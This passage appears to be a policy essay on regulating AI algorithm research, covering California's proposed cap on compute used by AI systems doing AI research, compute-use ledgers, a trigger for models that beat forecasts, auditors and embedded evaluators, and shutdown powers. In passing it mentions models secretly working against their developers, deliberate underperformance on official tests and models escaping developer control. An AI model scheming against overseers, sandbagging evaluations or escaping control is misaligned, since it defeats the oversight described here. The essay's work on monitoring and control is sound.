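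SB 1047 would also have let a state agency reset its compute threshold by regulation. The legislature considered letting the attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer in SB 53, but the California Assembly analysis shows that legislators struck the provision. Their decision to keep that power is understandable, because the threshold decides which companies have legal duties, and an agency that can move it can expand its own authority. Larks wanted the regulator's authority narrow for much the same reason. The drawback is that the people with the best information about algorithms can't change the threshold themselves and can only send a report to the legislature.

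### California's proposed cap on research compute

Moving a threshold does not address research done before a company trains its next large model, and the European Commission's count leaves out most of that research. In November 2026, California's Government Operations Agency proposed a rule aimed at some of this research in the report *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*.

The governor's press release, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), says the state should have the power to cap recursive self-improvement, which it describes as an AI model designing its own successor without human input. According to Wiblin, companies would report every quarter how they divide their computing power, including the share used by AI systems doing AI research. The state could cap that share if it judged the risk unacceptable. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill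 switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* lists the disclosure and the limit among the recommendations, alongside others on outside auditors and emergency shutdowns.

None of this is law. The legislature was due to return on 7 December. Wiblin noticed that the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, named several of the report's proposals when he welcomed it, but not the cap. Wiblin thinks full recursive self-improvement might become possible in the summer of 2027. If so, an ordinary bill would take effect about six months too late.

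The compute cap suits automated research better than it would suit human research. A person can think of a new algorithm without a computer, but an AI researcher needs chips both to think and to test its ideas. If a company has ten thousand AI agents working on its training methods, limiting their compute directly limits how much work they do, and the regulator doesn't have to know whether any of their ideas are good.

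The regulator does have to decide what "AI systems doing AI research" means. Suppose an AI model wrote ten of the twelve lines that the engineer changed in the training program. The engineer read and approved them, then started an experiment on 1,000 chips to test them. Writing the code took very little compute, and the experiment took far more. One could reasonably call the experiment human research with an AI assistant or AI research with a human supervisor. Wiblin says the law must define AI research so that companies can't escape the cap by relabelling it.

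A cap on the share of compute also doesn't cap the amount. Suppose the state limits AI-led research to 20% of a company's compute, and the company then buys enough chips to quadruple its total. It can now do four times as much AI-led research without breaking the rule. A limit on chip-hours would avoid this, but someone would have to set a fair limit for companies of very different sizes.

Even a tight cap allows small experiments. The cluster in the worked example can do 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations a year, so a 20% cap would allow about 2.5 × 10²⁵. The most compute-intensive of the 36 innovations that Barnett studied took 3.85 × 10²³ FLOP, so the company could repeat that research about 65 times a year within the cap. The cap would do more to slow large tests and AI researchers that run constantly than to stop a clever idea that needs little compute.

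The condition for imposing the cap is the hardest part of the plan to measure. Officials would have to judge whether the risk is "unacceptable" in research they may know only from a quarterly table. A law could replace this judgement with a number, for example by applying the cap automatically once AI agents use more than 30% of a company's research compute. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, describes "pacing" in roughly this way, with governments setting thresholds for automated AI research and companies that pass them moving compute and staff to other work. IFP was responding to a July 2026 letter in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to build the capacity to do this. A number would make the rule predictable, but somebody would still have to justify setting it at 30% rather than 25%.

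### Sorting a company's compute

A cap on research needs a way to measure research. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives the most detailed method. It avoids the problem of the twelve lines by counting all research that makes AI more capable, whether a person or an AI system leads it.

A company first logs everything its chips do, including the chip-hours and type of chip for each job. For a research job, the entry also includes the owner, the code and the data. It links to any AI agent that started the job and any agents the job started, so an inspector could follow a chain of automated research from one experiment to the next. For work that serves customers, the entry also includes the model, the number of tokens and whether the text will later be used for training. The log keeps the text only where the company hasn't promised to delete it.

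The company then converts the hours into a common unit, since a new chip can do much more in an hour than an old one. If a chip does twice the work of an H100, 1,000 hours on it count as 2,000 H100-hours. AI classifiers and human reviewers sort the jobs into those that improve capabilities and those that don't, and the company estimates how much of its hardware was idle.

Dean and Larsen give an example of the result:

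| Use | Share of compute |
|---|---|
| Research that improves capabilities | 64% |
| Serving customers, where the text doesn't feed into training | 19% |
| Serving customers, where it does | 2% |
| Idle | 7% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% |
| Other research | 4% |

The 2% counts towards capabilities because the company learns from it, which brings the capabilities share to 66%. In the example of a company under a pacing agreement, that share falls to 20%, and serving customers rises to 51%. The company could keep using its chips and earning money from them while doing less than a third as much capabilities research. This is attractive because a company that has spent billions on chips will resist any rule that leaves them switched off.

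As with California's cap, the effect depends on the company's total compute. If that total grew fourfold a year, the rate Heim and Koessler gave for the largest training runs, 20% of the new total would exceed 66% of the old one after about ten months.

The company would publish its figures perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error, and an outside auditor would check them. Dean and Larsen would first put the disclosure in the safety framework that SB 53 already requires, then move it somewhere with real penalties for false statements, such as a company's financial reports. They expect chief executives facing those penalties to check their staff's figures carefully, but accept that executives might lie or that employees might mislead them.

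#### What the 6% error covers

Dean and Larsen don't think their basic method is robust enough to verify a slowdown when companies have strong reasons to cheat. They argue that a design with additional auditing measures could keep the error to about 6% even then, but no company has yet run the full system under those conditions.

If the 6% margin means six percentage points of all compute, a company that reports using 20% for research might really be using 26%, which is 30% more than the limit allows. If it means 6% of the reported figure, the true share would be at most about 21%. Either margin would be small enough to distinguish a company that had cut its research to 20% from one still at 66%, but the wider one would cause problems under a treaty that punished anyone who reached 22%.

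An auditor can see from the log how many hours a job took, but not what the job was for. Dean and Larsen count compute as "capabilities" if it improves capabilities at all, even if it also improves safety. Their clear examples include experiments to improve algorithms, filtering training data and training a stronger model. They admit that a crisp definition is hard and that there are many edge cases.

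Work to stop a model from inventing facts makes it safer, and also more useful to a lawyer, a programmer or an AI agent doing research. Another team might study the numbers inside a model to find out how it represents deception, and happen to discover that a tenth of the network does nothing. The team was doing safety research, but someone could use its discovery to train a smaller model.

Dean and Larsen reply that the exact definition isn't very important, as long as nobody can use the "non-capabilities" part of the budget to gain a lot of capability. This is sensible, but someone has to know which projects could produce a large gain. In Wen and colleagues' study, experts did no better than chance at a similar prediction. So sorting the jobs still requires the expert judgement that counting chip-hours was supposed to replace.

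The need for judgment does come back, but in an easier form. Nobody has to say whether a method is new, how well it will work at full scale or which danger it might create. The purpose of a job is often obvious. Few people will dispute, for example, that a three-month training run for the next model belongs under capabilities. A regulator could also put every doubtful project in that category. The total would then overstate capabilities work rather than understate it, but under a 20% limit, the team working on invented facts would have to compete for chips with the team training the next model, and some useful safety research might not happen.

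To let outsiders check the sorting, companies would publish descriptions of perhaps 30 "non-capabilities" projects, chosen at random in proportion to their compute. If a tenth of the compute in that category belonged elsewhere, the chance of picking at least one misplaced project would be

1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.96.

If only 2% did, the chance of picking the project would be about 45% in any one report, though a company that reports every two weeks would need it to go unpicked many times. Someone who understands the research would still have to read the project's description and realise that it's in the wrong place.

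### When a model beats its forecast

Another rule could build on Larks's plan, which requires each company to file its expectations of a model before training it. Larks didn't say how far a model would have to depart from those expectations to count as a surprise. The trigger described below sets a numerical threshold. It is new here, not part of Larks's plan, and hasn't been tested.

Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* suggests a related rule, under which a company works out how fast it can safely improve its models and promises not to go faster, unless keeping that promise would let a clearly less cautious competitor get ahead. This speed limit applies to a company's progress as a whole, while the trigger applies to one model at a time. The paper also recommends better measurements and forecasts of progress in software.

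1. The regulator collects the training compute of existing models and their scores on a fixed set of tests, and fits a trend showing what score to expect from a given amount of compute.
2. Before training a model, the company files its planned compute and the score it expects.
3. After training, the regulator runs the tests.
4. It looks up how much compute the trend assigns to that score, and divides by the compute the company actually used.
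5. If the ratio is 3 or more, a review starts.

Suppose scores on the tests rise by 10 points for each tenfold increase in compute, and a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP typically scores 60. A company trains a model with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The trend predicts a score of 63.0, but the model scores 70.8, which the trend assigns to a run of 1.2 × 10²⁶. The ratio is

(1.2 × 10²⁶) / (2 × 10²⁵) = 6,

so the regulator opens a review. It knows that something made this run worth six ordinary ones. It doesn't yet know whether the cause was a new algorithm, better data or a leak of the test questions.

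By Gundlach and colleagues' estimates, a ratio of 3 would have caught both the change to reasoning models and the better division of compute between model size and data. The trigger also counts small improvements cumulatively. The engineer's twenty savings of 5%, if they multiply fully, give a ratio of about 2.8, and two more savings of the same size would start a review.

#### Noisy scores

Ordinary models score above or below the trend for reasons unrelated to new methods, such as slightly better data or bad luck on tests. On this scale, a ratio of 3 means beating the trend by 4.8 points. The next table shows how often the trigger would be wrong if scores were normally distributed around the trend.

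| Typical scatter (standard deviation) | Ordinary models flagged by mistake | Models with a true sixfold gain missed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | Almost none | 0.1% |
| 2 points | 0.9% | 7% |
| 4 points | 12% | 23% |

With 40 models a year and a scatter of 2 points, the regulator would start a needless review about once every three years. With a scatter of 4 points, it would start almost five a year, which a small team could still handle. Either would be much less work than screening thousands of changes to training programs, because each company makes many changes but finishes only a few models.

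The regulator would want a separate trend for each danger, since a model can be unusually good at hacking and ordinary at everything else. But more tests produce more false alarms. With ten independent tests and a scatter of 2 points on each, about 8% of ordinary models would exceed the limit on at least one. A test also stops being useful once every leading model scores 100%, because none of them can then beat the trend. The hacking tests that AISI used reached that point within months.

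#### A trend that moves

All companies improve their methods over time, so the regulator has to include the date in the trend. Otherwise, if methods improve threefold a year, the average model will have a ratio of 3 after twelve months and every company will be under review.

If the regulator allows for a threefold improvement each year but the true rate is sixfold, the average ratio doubles every year and reaches 3 after about 19 months. The regulator could prevent this by refitting the trend each quarter, but it might then miss a more important change. If every company speeds up together because AI systems are doing the research, each model looks normal beside the others. The regulator should therefore also keep an old trend that it never updates, and report how far the whole field has moved from it. Deciding how much movement is too much would again require judgement.

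#### Padded forecasts

The rule above compares a model's result with the public trend, so a company can't hide a ratio of 6 by predicting an excellent score for every model. That tactic would avoid surprises if the regulator compared the result only with the company's forecast.

The regulator can use the forecast to start a review before training begins. If a company says it expects 70.8 from a run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the regulator can calculate the ratio of 6 from the filing. Inflating the forecast would therefore bring the review forward. If a company forecast too low instead, its models would keep beating the forecasts, and after two or three the regulator would have good reason to doubt either the company's honesty or its understanding of its own models. The regulator should question a company that expected 63 and got 70.8 more closely than one that expected 70.8 and explained why.

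A company could also overstate its compute to make the model look less efficient and lower the ratio. The regulator can check the figure against the cloud bills and electricity records described earlier, and a company that exaggerates its compute also risks crossing a legal threshold. Deliberately doing badly on the regulator's tests is harder to deal with. However, companies like to advertise high scores when they launch a model, so a large difference between the advertised and official results would be easy to see.

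#### Gains after training

The trigger measures a model on the day of the test. If someone later finds a better harness, or a way to let the model reason for longer, the old ratio is out of date. A model with a ratio of 1.5 at launch would have a ratio of about 4.7 if it gained 5 points from a new harness.

To notice this, the regulator would have to keep access to the model and test it again, perhaps every three months, with the best tools available. It should compare the new score with both the original trend and the scores of other models in the same harness. If the harness adds 5 points to every model's score, no single model stands out, even though all of them have become more capable. The regulator also has to learn that the harness exists, which is fairly easy when developers publish it and much harder when one company keeps it for its own research.

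The trigger also doesn't help with a model that nobody submits. A small company that used 10²⁴ FLOP to match a model trained with 10²⁶ would have a ratio of 100, a very clear warning, but it might be below every threshold for filing a plan. The regulator could test any model that the public can use and estimate its compute from outside, but it would find such a company only after the model was on sale.

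When the trigger works, it starts a review but doesn't determine its outcome. If a model is six times more efficient than expected, the regulator's staff still have to find out whether the test leaked or the developer found a method that every competitor will soon be using.

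## Finding people able to judge the algorithm

When a model performs better than forecast, someone has to look inside the company to find out why. Larks doubted that government staff could do this well. Outside scientists, licensed auditors or researchers based at the company might do it instead. Whoever does it has to see unpublished methods and understand them. It also matters who pays these reviewers, who decides what to do about their findings and how long the review takes.

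### Government staff

AISI has shown that a government can hire technical people, and in 2025 it put its technical staff at more than 100. Its adverts for technical jobs offered between £65,000 and £145,000 a year, much of it a special allowance on top of ordinary civil-service pay. The top figure is about $190,000. The ordinary pay scale for American civil servants stopped at a similar level that year, $195,200, while Anthropic advertised research engineering jobs from around $300,000, excluding shares.

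Governments probably lose some of the best candidates because of that gap, but a regulator may not need many specialists. The invented example with 1,000 changes a year needed seven, and AISI could spare that many. Ten times as many changes would require 70, which AISI would struggle to spare because the same people write and run its tests. The European Commission said in 2025 that its AI Office had more than 125 staff, but that includes lawyers and policy officials, and the evaluation unit has only 36 people.

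Even excellent staff can't judge a method they haven't heard of. AISI sees what companies choose to show it, and it did not get Mythos 5.1 before release. CAISI's agreements concern models, so it is unclear whether they would cover a training method that no model uses yet. The Commission has more power under the AI Act, which lets its evaluators request access to a model on the European market, including its source code. By then the company has finished training, but the evaluators could still look for the cause of a surprising result.

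### Europe's panel of scientists

The AI Act also provides for a scientific panel of up to 60 experts, who must be independent of AI companies. The panel can send the Commission a "qualified alert", a reasoned warning about a particular model, if it suspects that the model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at European level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The second ground also covers models below 10²⁵ FLOP, since the Commission can designate those as posing systemic risk too.

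In the earlier example, a small company trains an excellent hacking model with only 10²⁴ FLOP. A panel member who tries the model might notice how capable it is, and the panel could then issue an alert giving the facts and its reasons. The Commission could respond by demanding documents, testing the model and designating it. If the risk were serious enough, the Commission could require the company to restrict or withdraw the model.

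The panel therefore addresses one of the worst gaps in a compute threshold without having to recognise a new algorithm. The criteria for designation include compute, data, test results and number of users, but not the novelty of the training method. The experts can start from a strange result and look for its cause.

However, they have no right to enter a company. To get unpublished information, they have to ask the Commission to request it, and the Commission may decline. They would probably never see a method that a company uses only internally. It isn't clear whether the panel has issued an alert yet. The Commission's August 2026 requests for information used powers that don't require an alert.

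### Licensing private reviewers

California has started to build a market in private reviewers. In September 2026, Governor Newsom signed two laws. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, private bodies that assess AI models for safety and risk. AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence and transparency. Newsom ordered state agencies to implement both quickly. Illinois takes a simpler approach and will require annual audits from 2028.

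CalMatters reports that the expert group that proposed California's cap on research compute also wanted the state to license auditors, called verification organisations. The state could revoke the licence of one that lost its independence or lacked technical expertise. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, relaying the Anadolu news agency, adds that these organisations would turn the state's standards into test procedures, assess companies continuously and give regulators their findings unredacted. According to the Governor of California, the checks would cover training and development as well as release. A reviewer with that access might see a new method before the model that used it was finished. The legislature would have to pass a bill before any of this could take effect.

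The state would still need some expertise of its own to decide which organisations are competent, but that is easier than judging algorithms. It could ask each organisation to predict the results of training runs, then compare the predictions with what happened, without its officials understanding the methods. Collecting enough results to tell skill from luck would take a year or two.

#### Who chooses the auditor

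Private reviewers depend on the companies they review. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October 2026 that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so that the companies will keep working with them. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the legislator behind AB 1405, had heard similar concerns from other evaluators. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), she asks what they avoid saying to keep their access and contracts.

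METR has traditionally relied on donations and has not charged AI companies for its evaluations, so the pressure on it can't come mainly from fees. But it does need access, and a company that dislikes a report can choose not to invite it back. Changing who pays would not solve this problem.

Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank in Washington, compares AI auditing to bond rating before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers of bonds could shop around for the rating they wanted. Shopping around can work even if every auditor is honest. Suppose five equally good auditors each score a method's risk out of 100, and their scores scatter around the true value with a standard deviation of 10 points. If the company can tell from past reports which auditor will be most lenient and always hires that one, its score will be about 12 points too low on average. If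 the state picks the auditor at random, the score will be right on average.

The California group asked the state to consider having officials assign evaluations to auditors. Siegel-Singh would have companies and governments pay into a common fund, an idea Anthropic has endorsed. Her organisation's *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) proposes a body that would accredit and fund evaluators. I think assignment matters more than pooled money, because assignment is what stops a company from dropping an auditor it dislikes. But it works only if the company also has to give the assigned auditor access.

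Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warns that organisations tend to do the minimum when they commission an assessment only because the law requires it. For a review of algorithms, the minimum could be documents that describe methods in general terms. The auditor would have to know enough about algorithms to notice what the documents left out.

Annual audits are also slow. DeepSeek's R1 followed OpenAI's o1 within about four months, so an auditor who visited a lab once a year might first learn of its new method from a competitor's paper.

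### Researchers with desks inside the company

In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to bringing in outside evaluators. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match him and spoke of "employee-like access". The two companies have since acted rather differently.

#### METR at Anthropic

On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving METR this kind of access. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters story, describes the terms. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions. METR may publicly question a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material.

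Other evaluators get less access than METR, which is in the top tier of three that Anthropic is developing. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate a narrow question and need permission to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is in this tier and is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of an Anthropic risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they may dispute.

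It is less certain whether METR can see how the models are built. The same story lists model architecture among the things still off limits, along with customer data and legally privileged information. But CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, a shorter Reuters story from the same day, says Anthropic may redact "certain model architecture details" from METR's reports. Redaction would still let the reviewers study a new design, though not describe it to others. A ban would keep them from seeing it, so a METR team under one might have missed the transformer, which was a new architecture.

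The team's first results suggest that it does see a lot of research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Algorithmic advances closely fit that description, so some of what METR read must have been about methods, or at least about ways of working that competitors could copy.

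METR also reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain how to combine it, even though they had access to it. Outsiders can't attempt their own interpretation because they can't see the evidence.

#### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose four organisations and gave each a separate job.

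| Assessor | Job | Length or scope |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests missed, and test its monitoring | The largest reinforcement learning run so far |
| Transluce | Review the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks |
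| Goodfire | Study the inside of models during training | No published end date |

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as offering assessors source code, training data and unfinished versions of models, "based on what each evaluation needs". But the assessors' work covers only how models behave and how well OpenAI monitors them. A change to the training program that cut compute by a factor of five and had no effect on deception would fall outside the four questions Apollo has agreed to answer, even if an Apollo researcher came across it.

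OpenAI also decides much of what the assessors see. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property, and that it selects the staff Apollo may speak to. The intellectual property ground would cover almost any valuable new training method.

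According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), none of the assessors can read the company's internal chat. If an employee who isn't on the approved list approaches Apollo, its researchers have to tell OpenAI before they can have a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other people, that no standards yet exist for this work and that it expects the relationships to deepen. Still, an employee worried about a new method would be unlikely to raise it with Apollo under this rule. Engineers inside Boeing knew about the 737 MAX's single sensor, and a reviewer's best chance of learning something like that is a private conversation.

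Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes another of Apollo's conditions. Apollo can't publish something it learnt only from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to describe these limits as essential to the deal. I agree that it is worth having, since readers can learn something from OpenAI's refusal to confirm a point.

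Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thinks OpenAI chose good assessors and deserves credit for doing any of this voluntarily. But he thinks it has not kept Altman's promise, and that Goodfire's part looks like contract work because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. The available terms support both of these points.

#### How much six people can read

The July attack on Hugging Face was an early test for outside reviewers. Two METR staff and Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher from another non-profit, spent six days in all at OpenAI. They had far more material than they could read, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Greenblatt wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing important details.

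That investigation covered one incident with a known date and victim. Without an incident to start from, reviewers of research methods would have to search every project in the company for one that might matter in a year's time. Six people with four months have about 100 working weeks between them, or perhaps 80 after holidays and meetings. At three weeks per review, as in the earlier example, they could examine about 27 methods if they did nothing else.

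Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord with the White House in September 2026. *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quotes a White House statement that gives them until the end of December to hire an external auditor and until 31 January 2027 to have minimum standards for internal controls. The reported terms cover the security and behaviour of models but don't mention new training methods.

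### Who can stop a model

A reviewer who finds something alarming can usually only write a report about it. METR, for example, cannot halt a training run at Anthropic. Somebody with legal authority has to act, and three American proposals give that authority to different people.

CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, citing Politico, describes a draft federal bill that Anthropic has circulated in Congress. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess each large company. Companies could pay them, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finishing the assessment. The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model, and no other part of the government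 could suspend it.

The judge could act only if a disaster was foreseeable and imminent, and only if it was likely to leave over 50 people dead or badly hurt or to cost upwards of $1 billion. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, defends the court's role in comments that Mowshowitz reproduces. He thinks the power to halt a model is substantial and needs a guard against abuse, but agrees that the bar can't be so high that nobody uses the power. He adds that the court could also halt a company's internal use of a model.

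Mowshowitz would instead have the government stop the model first and argue in court afterwards, since some mistakes with frontier AI can't be undone. He also points out that the break-in at Hugging Face would not have met the damage threshold. The US government already halts models without a formal procedure. In June 2026, it forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks.

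The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in the summer of 2026, would write testing requirements into federal law. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the House bill. Mowshowitz reads the draft as the FRONTIER Act with some provisions strengthened and others weakened, and also finds it weaker overall. Anthropic's draft would also override some state laws, but Cimino says the company plans to revise that part and wants states to keep a role in setting standards for evaluators.

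California's expert group would let officials order an immediate shutdown if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of a model. The company could then ask a court to lift the order. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the danger, and cancel the order once the danger had passed. California has no such power now, but the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work with the legislature on a real shutdown authority.

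California's order is clearly better for stopping a model that is attacking a hospital, because an hour might matter. Neither of these powers would do much about an algorithm. A method that makes training ten times cheaper poses no imminent risk to 50 particular people. The danger comes later, perhaps through a different company, so a judge who honestly applied the standard in Anthropic's draft would have to refuse the request.

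The clock also starts late. The 72 hours begin when the evaluator finishes, and an assessment like Apollo's takes four months. At the illustrative rate of sixfold progress a year, the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of

6^(4/12) ≈ 1.8

while the evaluators are working.

Courts may have to judge algorithms anyway. Mowshowitz reports that eight states suing OpenAI have asked for an order barring the company from creating models capable of recursive self-improvement until it can ensure that they will share human values. If a court granted the order, a judge would have to decide which research projects might lead to such a model, after hearing expert witnesses from each side.

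### Treaties that restrict research

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Barnett works, wants governments to restrict some algorithm research. Its researchers published a draft treaty in November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would cap the size of training runs and enforce the cap by tracking chips and checking how their owners use them. Member states would also prohibit dangerous research.

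The ban follows from Barnett's own results. If researchers could have developed about half of the important innovations under a strict compute limit, a treaty that capped only compute would slowly become less effective, which someone who thinks superintelligence could kill everyone will not accept.

The draft treaty has two tests for dangerous research: whether it advances towards superintelligence, and whether it makes compliance harder to verify. An international technical body would work out what these tests mean in practice, and national governments would enforce the ban on their own researchers.

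The verification test seems workable. For example, a method for splitting one large training run across hundreds of small, scattered clusters would make such runs harder to find by looking for big data centres. An expert could see that from a description of the method, without predicting what any model could do.

The other test requires the judgement that experts have found hardest. A committee asked in 2017 whether the transformer was an advance towards superintelligence might well have said no and worried more about capsule networks. Members of a treaty body could also disagree as much as the NeurIPS reviewers who flagged papers for ethical concerns. Their decisions might carry criminal penalties, and governments might suspect that those decisions favoured a rival.

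The treaty body could reduce the need for judgement by banning whole categories of work, such as anything that makes language models cheaper to train. That ban would cover FlashAttention, the engineer's twelve lines, and a lot of useful work on cheaper medical and scientific models. The treaty's supporters accept this because they think stopping a harmless project by mistake does far less harm than allowing a dangerous one to continue. Readers who think the risk is much lower will feel that the ban sacrifices far too much useful work. But a broad ban is easier to apply consistently than a narrow one, which matters a lot for a rule that rival governments must both trust.

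### One body for everything

Dean Ball, an AI policy writer who has since joined OpenAI, objects that no single licensing body can cover a technology this broad. The same language model may answer a patient's questions and check a bridge design, and nobody has the expertise of both a medical regulator and a building inspector. Guidelines by O'Shaughnessy and his colleagues support his objection by calling for evaluators with expertise in fields from privacy and mental health to cybersecurity and physical safety.

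This objection seems right about a body that would license every use of AI. It is weaker against one that examines a few dangers at a few companies, and the California group's report covers only catastrophic risk. Private reviewers can also specialise, as SecureBio does.

Judging an algorithm still requires broad expertise, because one training method can affect every ability a model has. A biologist and a security expert could each wrongly conclude that a method had little to do with their subject. Several specialist bodies would therefore need a central office to collect the evidence about a method and decide who should examine it.

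Larks's safeguards were meant to keep a regulator from becoming slow, political or too close to the companies. They work well for testing models, but each has a drawback when applied to reviewing algorithms.

A reviewer of algorithms has to read almost everything, because the important change may be in a dull file. This is compatible with the narrow authority Larks wanted if the reviewer has wide access but very little power. METR has roughly this position at Anthropic, where it can look at a great deal but can't order anything.

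If a regulator has, say, 90 days to review a method, the law has to specify what happens if the reviewers still don't understand it by then. If the company may go ahead, the most confusing methods get through most easily. If the company has to wait, the regulator has no reason to hurry, and Larks's deadline no longer serves its purpose. I would let the company go ahead with a training run of limited size, since a regulator can check that limit and the run would produce some of the missing evidence.

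**Cooling-off periods** make people wait before they move between a regulator and the companies it oversees. OpenAI's rules for its assessors also include them. They would have a large effect in such a small field. Among the people who worked on the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar has gone to Anthropic, Ball to OpenAI and Michael Chen to California's Office of Emergency Services. A researcher who could earn $300,000 a year at a company but spends three years in government at $195,000 would lose $315,000 in pay. If no AI company could hire them for a year afterward, they could lose another $300,000 if they found no other work. A government that wants both good reviewers and long cooling-off periods should probably pay people during the wait.

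The table sets out how each arrangement would handle a new algorithm.

| Arrangement | Sees unpublished methods? | Can understand them? | Who pays? | Who decides? | How fast? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI and CAISI | Only if the company shares them | Often, but they have few people to spare | Taxpayers | Mostly the company, since testing is voluntary | Around a model's release |
| EU scientific panel | Only if the Commission requests them | Probably, with enough detail | The EU | The Commission | After someone notices an unusual model |
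| Licensed auditors | Possibly, under California's proposals | Depends on how strictly the state licenses them | AI companies, directly or through a fund | State officials, if the legislature agrees | Continuous in California's proposals, yearly in Illinois |
| METR at Anthropic | Many, though perhaps not architecture | Partly, and Anthropic's own staff are unsure too | Mainly donors | Anthropic | Weeks for its first report |
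| OpenAI's assessors | Those relevant to an agreed question | Partly | Terms differ | OpenAI | Six weeks to four months |
| Research treaty | It would have to | Better for verification than for future abilities | Member governments | An international body and national governments | Ideally before the research starts |
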